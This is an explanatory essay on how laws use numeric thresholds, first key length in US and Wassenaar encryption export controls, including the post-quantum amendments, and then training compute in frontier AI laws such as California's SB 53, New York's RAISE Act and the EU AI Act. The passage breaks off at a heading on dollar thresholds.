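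Rivest went further and argued that any attempt to regulate confidentiality by regulating encryption "must fail". That claim is too strong for the munitions entry, which covered products capable of keeping information secret. A product that did both Alice's job and Charles's would plainly have that capability, and the State Department could quickly have designated it a munition. Rivest himself accepted that his method counts as encryption under a definition that includes every way of achieving confidentiality.

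Rivest's point is much stronger against the exemption for authentication software. Officials applied the exemption to one product at a time, but in his example the secrecy appeared only when two harmless products were used together on a network. The government could have controlled all authentication software, but that would have restricted programs that banks and much of the internet relied on. It could have made the exemption depend on the user's intention, but Alice and Bob, the users in the example, did not intend to hide anything. Demanding authentication keys would have been worse, because anyone who holds such a key can forge messages as well as identify the real ones. Rivest thought this power too dangerous for any government to have.

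Few people seem to have used chaffing and winnowing in practice. Within two years American companies could export ordinary encryption, which is simpler.

### Forty bits, fifty-six bits

While these disputes went on, the government was already moving towards numerical limits. In 1992 it had agreed with software publishers to quickly approve mass-market programs for export if they used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. This is why early web browsers came in a strong version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

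On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved all encryption except military systems from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. In a memorandum accompanying his *Executive Order 13026*, Clinton (1996) provided that encryption would return to the munitions list if a new export statute did not allow adequate controls. The State Department's companion rule in the Federal Register (1996) put the word "military" in front of the old entry. The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) still includes the wording about the capability of maintaining secrecy, but applies it only to military systems.

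The new civilian rules took effect on 30 December 1996, 45 days after the president's order. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) sorted products largely by key length:

- Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a single review lasting seven days, after which the maker could export it much like other software.
- Products with keys of up to 56 bits could go abroad until the end of 1998, if the exporter promised to help build "key recovery" systems and renewed its permission every six months.
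- Products with longer keys needed a licence, which officials considered case by case, unless they offered key recovery.

Key recovery lets someone other than the user give the key, or the readable message, to officials with legal authority to ask for it. The government wanted key recovery to become standard worldwide and offered companies the 56-bit concession in return. The 56-bit limit was therefore part of a bargain as well as a judgment about when encryption became dangerous.

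The bureau's concession covered "56-bit key length DES or equivalent strength", which let officials judge ciphers whose keys were not comparable by their strength instead of their key length. The bureau also justified controls on software by citing the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information", a phrase that describes Rivest's scheme less well than the older wording about secrecy does.

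After the transfer, the rules still exempted printed source code but not the same code on a disk, although the bureau reserved the right to control printed code that a computer could easily scan. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed its source code in books, exported the books lawfully under this exemption, and scanned the pages in Europe to rebuild the program.

### A machine for testing 56-bit keys

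The 56-bit figure came from DES, a cipher that had been a federal standard since 1977. IBM designed DES, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, modified it. Cryptographers had long suspected that its keys were too short. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, tested this by building a machine that tried one key after another until it found the right one.

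A 56-bit key has

2⁵⁶ = 72,057,594,037,927,936 ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values.

According to EFF, its machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second. Trying every key would therefore take

7.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 8.8 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 819,000 seconds, or about nine and a half days.

EFF's machine needs to try half the possible keys on average to find the right one, which takes a little under five days. In a public contest that month, it found the key in 56 hours, after trying about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ keys, a quarter of the total. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet.

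The machine was an ordinary personal computer connected to a large number of custom chips. Rambus' *DES Key Search* describes more than 37,000 search units running at once. Each unit decrypted a sample with one key after another and passed any key that gave a plausible result to the computer, which applied a stricter test. Rambus gives a slightly higher speed, 92 billion keys a second, which fits the average search time of 4.5 days in Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998). EFF and Rambus put the cost at under $250,000 and Dr. Dobb's Journal at $220,000. Most of the money went on design, so a second machine would have been cheaper.

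The other rows apply the same speed to the other key lengths in the rules, as a rough comparison. The machine could attack only DES, so these rows assume equally fast machines built for other ciphers.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 88 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 years |
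| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

Six months later, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers won another contest in 22 hours and 15 minutes. A government could build 256 such machines and search all possible 64-bit keys in nine and a half days, for at most $64 million. Hardware also gets cheaper, and each time the same money buys twice as many guesses per second, every key is effectively one bit shorter.

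EFF built the machine to discredit officials' claims that breaking one DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. EFF published the complete design, but only as a printed book, because putting it on the internet might have been a crime under the export rules.

### Did the machine change the law?

In September 1998, two months after EFF's announcement, the government said that companies could export 56-bit products after a single review, without promising key recovery. The timing suggests that the announcement influenced this decision by showing that a small charity could break a cipher the government treated as a strategic secret.

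However, the government had offered to allow exports of 56-bit products in 1996, long before the machine existed. That offer was due to expire at the end of 1998, so officials would have had to decide what to do about 56-bit products by then anyway. Direct evidence that the machine influenced their decision is hard to find. The machine also came as little surprise to specialists. In EFF's announcement, Schneier said that people had known for years that such a machine was possible, and that the news was how cheaply EFF had built it.

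Trade pressure is better documented. The rule of December 1996 lists the "economic competitiveness" of American encryption manufacturers among its aims. EFF's announcement cites a count from the previous December that found DES in 466 American products and 281 foreign ones, so foreign customers who could not buy from an American company had many alternatives. American export law normally let companies argue that a control was pointless because rivals abroad sold the same thing. Clinton's order ruled out this argument for encryption, which suggests that his administration expected to hear it often.

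In *Export licensing*, a later rule, the Commerce Department responded to comments from companies and others on the 1996 version. Several wanted exemptions that the State Department had once allowed, such as one for shipping components to an American firm's foreign subsidiary, and Commerce added them. The National Association of Manufacturers and a coalition of Silicon Valley software companies submitted arguments in the Bernstein case. In 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the controls, partly because they thought American firms were losing sales.

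The largest change came in January 2000, when new rules freed keys of every length for export. The machine's demonstration that 56-bit keys were weak cannot explain this change, since on security grounds alone it was a reason to release 56-bit products and keep control of stronger ones. The machine's main effect was probably on the market. John Gilmore, who led the project, predicted that products offering only DES would no longer sell. If he was right, permission to export them was worth little, and companies had more reason to press for longer keys. This evidence suggests that trade pressure did most to change the law and that the machine made the pressure harder to resist. The Bernstein litigation probably helped too, since the new rules were especially generous to published source code.

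### Wassenaar, the 2000 rule and the surviving number

American companies also complained that their foreign rivals worked under looser rules. The forum for dealing with this was the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and had 33 member states at the time. Its members agree on common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement is not a treaty, so each state has to put the lists into its own law, which takes time. The United States adopted decisions from 2019 only in March 2021, in *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021), published in the Federal Register. One change allowed the armour level of unarmed vehicles derived from civilian ones to be defined by equivalent standards from elsewhere, as well as by the 1985 American standard already in use.

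In December 1998 the members agreed to stop controlling symmetric encryption with keys of up to 56 bits, and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. They set separate limits for asymmetric encryption according to the mathematical problem each method relies on. The 64-bit limit loosened the rules for American companies but tightened them for many other members, which had previously left mass-market software of any strength uncontrolled. The members dropped that limit two years later.

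The American rule of 14 January 2000 loosened controls well beyond what Wassenaar required. After a single technical review, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to businesses and individuals almost anywhere, and could sell retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could post publicly available source code on the internet if they notified the government. A further rule that October let exporters classify some less sensitive products themselves (Federal Register, 2000). Both rules kept the restrictions on exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea.

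The government did this while keeping the threshold, and the main entry in the 2001 *Commerce Control List* still covers cryptography with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits. A technical note excludes "parity bits", which only check the rest of the key for errors, from the count. Programmers write a DES key as 64 bits, eight of which are parity bits, so without the note somebody could have argued that it was over the limit.

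The 56-bit threshold is still in the American entry because officials changed the consequences of exceeding it. In 1996, it was the longest key that a company could export on easier terms without building in key recovery. Now it is the length above which a product is on the control list. Ordinary phones and web browsers use keys of at least 128 bits, so the threshold no longer separates strong encryption from weak. Almost everything is above it, and exceptions allow most of these products to be exported with a review, a report or no paperwork.

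The exemption for authentication has also survived. Current guidance from the Commerce Department's export bureau, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines authentication to include verifying a message's origin or content. A program that did only Alice's part of Rivest's scheme would still be outside the main encryption entry.

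## Post-quantum cryptography and the export control list

The 56-bit threshold applies only to symmetric encryption. For asymmetric encryption, the same entry on the American control list (5A002) listed the mathematical problems an attacker would have to solve. That part of the entry did not cover algorithms that relied on other problems, however strong they were.

In the 2008 text of *Category 5*, the part of the list that includes encryption, entry 5A002 covered an asymmetric algorithm if its security was based on one of three things:

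- "Factorization of integers in excess of 512 bits (e.g., RSA)";
- discrete logarithms in "a multiplicative group of a finite field" larger than 512 bits, as in the original Diffie-Hellman method;
- discrete logarithms in any other group, above 112 bits, as in Diffie-Hellman on an elliptic curve.

### Factoring, logarithms and lattices

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring. Anyone can multiply the primes 53 and 61 on paper to get 3,233, but someone given only 3,233 has to search for the primes. RSA keys use far larger numbers. A 512-bit number has about 155 digits, and researchers factored one in 1999, a year after the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement set the 512-bit limit.

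A discrete logarithm is a hidden exponent. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree to take powers of 5 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Alice secretly chooses the exponent 6 and sends Bob the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. Bob secretly chooses 15 and sends 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper who saw 8 and 19 would have to recover one of the exponents. That is easy with such small numbers, but nobody knows how to do it on an ordinary computer when 23 is replaced by a well-chosen prime of 600 digits. Elliptic curves use points on a curve instead of remainders, which makes the problem harder, so shorter keys are enough.

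In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody is known to have built one that large. But a spy can record messages now and decrypt them later, so cryptographers have been developing post-quantum methods. These run on ordinary computers and rely on problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve.

Many post-quantum methods use lattices, which are regular grids of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but usually in hundreds of dimensions. One hard problem is finding the grid point closest to a given point that lies slightly off the grid. You can see the answer on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions, with only an awkward description of the grid, no known method finds it in a reasonable time, even on a quantum computer.

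A small example shows how this can hide a message. Alice picks two secret numbers, x = 4 and y = 7, and calculates with remainders after division by 101. She publishes three equations, each of them wrong by one:

12x + 33y ≈ 78

58x + 21y ≈ 75

90x + 5y ≈ 93

The exact answers are 77, 76 and 92. From these, anybody could find x and y by school algebra. That method fails when the answers contain small errors, so an attacker has to look for the secret whose exact answers lie closest to the published ones, which is the grid problem again.

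To send Alice a single bit, Bob adds some of her equations together. The first and third give x + 38y ≈ 70. If the bit is 0, he sends that. If it is 1, he adds 50, about half of 101, and sends x + 38y ≈ 19. Alice knows that x + 38y is really 68. She subtracts 68 from 19, adds 101 and gets 52, which is close to 50, so the bit is 1. If Bob had sent 70, she would have got 2, which is close to 0.

Kyber, a lattice scheme published in 2017, follows the same principle with 512 to 1,024 secret numbers and remainders after division by 3,329. People use it to agree on a 256-bit secret key.

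### Kyber under the old text

Take a product that performs Kyber and nothing else. The opening words of the old entry required digital cryptography with some function "other than authentication or digital signature", and setting up secret keys satisfies that. None of the clauses that follow fits:

- The clause on symmetric algorithms with keys above 56 bits does not apply, because Kyber has a public key and a private key.
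- The factoring clause does not apply, because an attacker has nothing to factor.
- The clause on finite fields does not apply, because Kyber hides no exponent.
- The clause on "other" groups comes closest. Mathematicians do count a lattice as a group. But the counterpart of a logarithm there is simple division, which is easy, so Kyber's security cannot depend on it.
- A separate paragraph covered "quantum cryptography". It meant setting up a key by measuring quantum properties of a physical system, whereas Kyber is ordinary software.

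The part of entry 5A002 on asymmetric cryptography contained only a list, with no general term that a court could interpret to cover new techniques. A court could therefore hardly have done what the Law Lords did with the definition of an embryo, when they relied on the general words "live human embryo".

The drafters also had warning. Robert McEliece had published an encryption method based on error-correcting codes in 1978, Shor's result dated from 1994, and the lattice method NTRU dated from 1996. When the Wassenaar members agreed on their list in 1998, they described the encryption that people were using, which was reasonable at the time, but they then left the list of algorithms unchanged for 20 years.

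### How large was the gap?

In practice the gap was probably small. Kyber is too cumbersome to encrypt a long message, so a program uses it to agree on a key and then encrypts the message with a fast symmetric cipher, usually AES with a key of at least 128 bits. That cipher alone brought the product within the old entry. Many early adopters also combined a post-quantum method with an elliptic curve, in case the new method proved weak. In 2016 Google tested the lattice scheme NewHope in Chrome together with a curve of about 255 bits, more than twice the limit.

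A product could fall outside the definition only if it left out the symmetric cipher, such as a chip or software library that handled only key agreement. The buyer could add AES, which is widely available. In 2008 even that product would have fallen under a companion entry, 5A992, which applied lighter controls to other equipment "containing encryption". The Commerce Department later removed that paragraph from the entry.

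The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019) that commercial products already used post-quantum algorithms which no Wassenaar control covered, and that it wanted "a level playing field" between old and new methods. It did not claim that anything dangerous had escaped control. It put products with either kind of algorithm under the same licence exception, and its general guidance explains that no level of encryption is "unexportable" under that exception. A company whose product fell outside the entry would therefore mainly have avoided paperwork.

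### The amendment of 2018 and 2019

The Wassenaar members, by then 42 states, agreed on the change in December 2018. The United States put it into force within six months, on 23 May 2019, without a new act of Congress. A 2018 statute also exempted the bureau from publishing a draft and inviting comments. The bureau gave priority to post-quantum cryptography and four other technologies it considered essential to national security. It did not make most of the other changes agreed in 2018 until September 2020. Three months later, the bureau (2020) acknowledged that it had accidentally introduced errors into several entries, including 5A002, when making those changes.

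The 2019 amendment kept the old problems and added three new families of asymmetric algorithm:

- those based on finding the shortest or closest vector in a lattice, with NewHope, Frodo, NTRUEncrypt, Kyber and Titanium as examples;
- those based on "finding isogenies between Supersingular elliptic curves", with Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation (SIKE) as the example;
- those based on "decoding random codes", with McEliece and Niederreiter as examples.

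An isogeny is a special kind of map from one elliptic curve to another, and the attacker has to find a secret one. Codes here are error-correcting codes, the kind that let a phone repair a garbled signal. In McEliece's method, the sender deliberately garbles the message, and only the holder of the private key knows the structure that makes it easy to repair.

The amendment also changed the entry's main term. The earlier text, as Export Law Blog quotes it, referred to encryption "in excess of 56 bits of symmetric key length, or equivalent". A technical note limited "equivalent" to listed sizes for factoring and discrete logarithms, so the term did not cover all encryption of similar strength. The new term, "described security algorithm", means any algorithm that the note describes. The bureau said it made the change because methods for establishing equivalence between older and post-quantum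 cryptography "are not settled".

For elliptic curves, the equivalence is simple. The best general attack takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve, so breaking a 112-bit curve takes roughly 2⁵⁶ steps, the same as trying every 56-bit key. The strength of a lattice scheme depends on several things, including the number of dimensions, the size of the errors and the divisor, and experts disagree about how to count the resources the best attacks need, so it is hard to say exactly which lattice scheme matches a 56-bit key. Kyber would still have easily met an open test of equivalent strength, because even its smallest version aims to be about as strong as AES with a 128-bit key. Only much weaker schemes would have been open to dispute.

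The drafters chose not to set a minimum size for the new families. A symmetric cipher with a 40-bit key is outside the entry, but Alice's scheme with two secret numbers, which a schoolchild could break, appears to be inside it. Similarly, under the rules for mass-market products, symmetric keys trigger a duty to classify or report the product only above 64 bits, whereas a listed post-quantum algorithm triggers it at any size. This over-inclusion probably does little harm, since nobody has much reason to sell a lattice scheme that weak.

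A bigger weakness is that the asymmetric half of the entry is still a list of techniques. The terms "post-quantum, quantum-safe or quantum-resistant" appear in a technical note, but only as names for the new algorithms on the list. An algorithm that resists quantum computers in some other way is not covered. In 2018 cryptographers already knew of one unlisted family, based on solving systems of quadratic equations in many unknowns. Its omission matters little because its main successes are in digital signatures, which the entry exempts.

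The drafters could have covered every asymmetric algorithm used for confidentiality and then exempted small RSA and Diffie-Hellman keys. British law takes this approach to embryos for implantation, naming what it permits. A list is easier for exporters, who can check it without estimating how strong an algorithm is. The symmetric clause also covers products that use unlisted asymmetric algorithms, as long as those products keep using AES.

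### What happened to the named examples

Most of the examples came from a competition that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, was running to choose new American standards. Several soon dropped out of the competition.

| Example in the 2019 text | Family | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Titanium | Lattices | NIST eliminated it in January 2019, before the American rule took effect |
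| NewHope | Lattices | NIST eliminated it in 2020 |
| NTRUEncrypt | Lattices | Its designers merged it with a similar scheme, and NIST chose Kyber instead |
| Frodo | Lattices | NIST did not choose it, though Germany's cybersecurity agency recommends it |
| Kyber | Lattices | NIST published a version as a standard in August 2024 |
| SIKE | Isogenies | Researchers broke it in July 2022 |
| McEliece and Niederreiter | Codes | A modern version combining the two ideas remains unbroken, but NIST passed it over in 2025 |

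Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two mathematicians in Leuven, broke SIKE by recovering a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core. They exploited extra information that SIKE publishes about its secret isogeny so that both sides can arrive at the same key. Without that information, finding an isogeny still seems to be hard. The list's isogeny category therefore remains relevant to other isogeny schemes for agreeing on keys, although its only named example is broken. One could argue that SIKE itself no longer fits the category, because a broken algorithm has no "security" to be based on anything, but this makes little practical difference.

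Kyber's standardisation also tested the list, because NIST altered some details and renamed the scheme ML-KEM. If the entry had named only Kyber, exporters could have argued that it didn't cover ML-KEM. It covers both because it names the mathematical family and gives Kyber as an example. The example is useful because cryptographers usually describe Kyber's security in terms of noisy equations like Alice's, not the shortest or closest vector problems named in the entry. The problems are closely related, but without the example a lawyer might have disputed whether Kyber's security was "based on" the ones in the entry.

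In March 2025 NIST selected HQC, a scheme based on codes, as a backup in case someone finds a weakness in lattice-based schemes. The 2019 text does not mention HQC, so whether it is covered depends on what counts as a "random" code. HQC's codes are random except for a repeating pattern, which makes the keys shorter. They very probably still qualify, because McEliece's codes, the drafters' leading example, also have a hidden structure and only look random.

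The drafters did well to describe each family by its underlying problem and to use products only as illustrations. The bureau amended 5A002 again in March 2021 without changing the three families, and they do not seem to have changed since. It could delete SIKE, just as it removed a note about lasers in 2015 because some of the technologies the note mentioned no longer existed.

Adding a family to the control list could be harder. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so agreement has become much more difficult since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the United States introduced export controls on quantum computers in parallel with a group of allies, without waiting for consensus among Wassenaar members.

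### Encryption that is switched off

In 2015 the bureau had fixed another part of entry 5A002, where the problem arose from the risk of deliberate evasion. Some manufacturers ship equipment with its encryption disabled and later sell the customer a licence key to turn it on. In 2010 the Wassenaar lists introduced "cryptographic activation" to deal with this. Equipment that could not encrypt until activated was exempt, provided that the manufacturer kept the key secure and tied it to that equipment.

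Five years later, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), the bureau reported a loophole. The original definition had not explicitly excluded "certain circumstances" in which a manufacturer could get round the controls. The bureau did not describe these circumstances, but a company could, for example, ship thousands of routers with encryption disabled, treat them as exempt, and then publish one password that unlocked the encryption on all of them.

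The current definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation*, requires the activating mechanism to be "uniquely bound" either to a single item or to one customer who owns several. The tool that performs the activation can also need its own licence, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the controls by exporting a router and its activation key separately.

The drafting was still awkward. By 2019 the entry covered encryption that was usable, already activated, or capable of activation "by means of 'cryptographic activation' not employing a secure mechanism". Read literally, this could miss the router with a universal password. Such a password is not tied to one item or customer, so using it is not "cryptographic activation" at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) changed the words to "by any means other than secure 'cryptographic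 activation'", which plainly covers the router. The bureau called this an editorial change that did not alter the entry's scope. Officials may well have always applied the rule to such routers, but the new wording is safer. The bureau's guidance page still quotes the old phrase.

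## Training compute as a legal threshold for AI

Most legislators who wanted to regulate only the most capable AI models identified them by training compute, much as American officials had once used key length for encryption. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. As far as outside experts could tell, no model had yet reached the 10²⁶ threshold. Both thresholds were provisional, and the order required the Commerce Department to set its own and keep them updated. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished.

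The higher figure remains in state law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

### What each law counts

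California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report on it on release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

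New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed an amendment that largely rewrote it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text has the same threshold and counting rule as California's law.

The European Union set its figure ten times lower, at 10²⁵. The AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to a recital in the act's explanatory preamble, the total includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training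 data.

In Europe, exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can try to show that its model should not be classified this way, and the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In California and New York, a model below 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

The American definitions also contain an older kind of limit, because they require a foundation model to be "trained on a broad data set". That phrase describes today's language models well. But a system that learned mostly by acting in simulated worlds might use far more than 10²⁶ operations, and lawyers could still dispute whether its experience was a data set.

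### How capability came apart from training compute

When officials chose these numbers, developers were making models more capable mainly by enlarging pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Larger runs produced better models fairly predictably. Three techniques have since weakened the link between the size of a pre-training run and the capability of the model.

The first is reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which the developer adjusts the model according to its scores on tasks such as mathematics problems. Developers began doing this on a large scale in 2024. The computation counts towards the legal thresholds, but it can improve a model's reasoning more than the same amount of further pre-training. The same total can therefore produce a more capable model.

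OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August, yet GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* by Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI development. This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI has published neither figure. Epoch argued that OpenAI could make faster progress by applying more reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by attempting another enormous pre-training run. It expected the next generation to use more compute again. A regulator who ranked these two models by training compute would probably have rated GPT-4.5 as the more capable.

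Developers can also spend more computation when somebody uses the model. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

This takes very little computation compared with training. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 fragments per attempt would use about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations for all 20 attempts. Doing this for a million problems would still take less than 1 per cent of the 6 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the model in the earlier example. None of these laws counts the computation used to run a model, which would be hard to count in advance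 because users decide how much to use.

Distillation causes the most trouble for the thresholds because it lets a model benefit from computation spent on another model. A developer has a large model, the teacher, answer many questions, and then trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) fine-tuned an existing model of 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its much larger R1 model. The student scored 72.6 per cent on a set of difficult school competition problems. The same small model scored 47 per cent when the company instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly.

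California's counting rule covers modifications to "a preceding foundation model". A student is a different model from its teacher, so on the natural reading the teacher's training compute does not count towards the student's total. The European recital on synthetic data narrows this gap a little by covering the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, which is usually a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher.

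New York's legislators had seen this problem, and the National Law Review described their law as also covering models made by "knowledge distillation". The original version required both 10²⁶ operations and compute costs above $100 million for an ordinary frontier model, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition. The amended text drops the distillation provision, which was the only clause in these state laws written for a technique that avoids the compute threshold.

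### A newer model below the threshold

Suppose one company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 40 trillion fragments of text. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per fragment, that takes

6 × 10¹² × 4 × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is more than twice the American threshold.

Two years later, another company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion fragments, using better data and a better training method. This takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reinforcement learning adds 6 × 10²⁴, for a total of 3 × 10²⁵, an eighth of the older model's total. Suppose the two models perform equally well on every test that a regulator cares about. Only the older one is a frontier model in California and New York, but both exceed the European threshold. After another round of similar progress, a third model could match them with less than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below the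 European threshold too.

An eightfold saving in two years is in line with a well-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The plausible range was wide, from roughly 5 to 14 months. At the slow end, two years of progress would reduce the older model's requirement only to about 7 × 10²⁵, still below the American threshold.

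More recently, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, removed or replaced individual improvements in small models to measure what each contributed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, far short of the 22,000-fold total implied by the earlier estimate. Most of the rest seemed to come from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models. So a small developer should not expect the compute needed to train every model to fall eightfold every two years. The largest developers, whose models are the ones near the thresholds, have probably gained the most.

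The example also leaves out distillation. If the second company had distilled the first company's model, it could have needed even less compute, and it would have had no duties under SB 53. If the first company had distilled its own model, it would still have been a "frontier developer" because of the teacher model. It would have had to manage the teacher's risks, including those from internal use, but would not have had to publish a report when it released the student model.

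### The case for counting compute anyway

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds only as a first filter. They argue that a regulator should use training compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then use capability tests and other evidence to decide what the developer must do.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a model exists, when its capabilities cannot yet be tested. A company planning a very large training run knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, and can estimate the total compute by multiplying the number of chips by their effective speed and the duration of the run. An outsider can check the estimate against data centre records, whereas the result of a capability test depends partly on how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform. A compute threshold also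 spares small companies from paying for an elaborate assessment to find out that the law does not apply to them.

California wrote much of this reasoning into its act. Under the text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), officials reviewing the definitions must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over any test of capability, even an improved one.

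Hooker (2024) is much more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. The techniques described above support her argument, but they weaken a threshold less when it serves as a filter than when it serves as a final test. A filter that catches too many models creates unnecessary paperwork for some developers, while the harm from missing a dangerous model depends on whether the law has another way to cover it.

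Europe's law lets the Commission designate models that fall below the compute threshold, although somebody must first notice them. California's law has no such mechanism. Its legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The argument that compute is only a first filter is therefore convincing for the European law but rather weak for the American ones, where the threshold also settles which models are covered.

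### Who can change the number

All these texts provide for review, but they give very different people the power to act.

| Law or draft | Threshold | Updating clause |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | The Commission amends it when necessary |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | A state department makes yearly recommendations to the Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | A state office reports yearly from 2028, with any recommended changes |
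| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10²⁶ operations | A federal official makes yearly recommendations to Congress from 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $100 million of computing power | The Homeland Security secretary updates it by rule every year |

The Commission can raise or lower its threshold through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This makes its power easier to use than the British power to extend the definition of an embryo.

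The AI Act's compute threshold may need to change. The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend it, but these can require opposite changes, and a single number cannot address both. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Better hardware is a reason to raise it, since more developers can then exceed it with models that are no longer among the most advanced.

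In practice, the pressure to change the threshold has come from concern that it covers too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure, although the Commission has the power to change it quickly.

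California considered a similar power but dropped it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation to keep up with technology, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that under the final act, the Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, 15 months after the governor signed the act.

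The department must also recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", a standard that changes as the leading models do. If leading companies start training models with 10²⁷ operations, that is a reason to raise the threshold, even though a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be no safer than before. The instruction makes sense for keeping burdens off smaller companies, but much less sense for preventing catastrophes.

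In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and would have the director of a federal AI standards centre recommend new definitions each year. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the bill would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. This would probably include much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

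The draft's transparency rules, including the yearly recommendations, would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. This is a crude way to keep the definition up to date, but it would force Congress to look at it again. If Congress failed to agree, the lapse could also leave no federal definition.

### A threshold in dollars

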